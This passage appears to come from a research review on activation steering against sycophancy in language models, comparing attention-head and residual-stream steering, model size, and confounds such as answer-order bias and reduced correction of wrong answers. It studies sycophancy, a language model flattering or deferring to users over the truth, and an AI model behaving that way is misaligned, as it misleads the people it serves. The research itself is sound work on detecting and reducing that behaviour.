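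A direction may also be easier to use in another part of the network. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering attention heads reduced sycophancy more effectively than steering the residual stream. The two small models may therefore still have a usable signal in their attention heads, even though a residual-stream direction failed in them.

Model size is also a plausible explanation, but the evidence is limited. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' study, selective steering worked at 11% to 25% of the layers in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 31% to 54% in the 30-billion-parameter one. But Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as the larger Qwen model. None of these studies applied one method to models ranging from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of differences in method.

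Finally, a sycophancy score depends on how the model has to answer. In a multiple-choice test, steering can change a preference for the word "Agree" or the letter A without changing deference to the user. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) checks for this by reversing the order of the options and steering along a random direction. Kelkar and colleagues also asked every question with the options in both orders, because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that steering against sycophancy also made the model less likely to correct wrong answers, and that the size of this effect depended on how much the model could write before answering.
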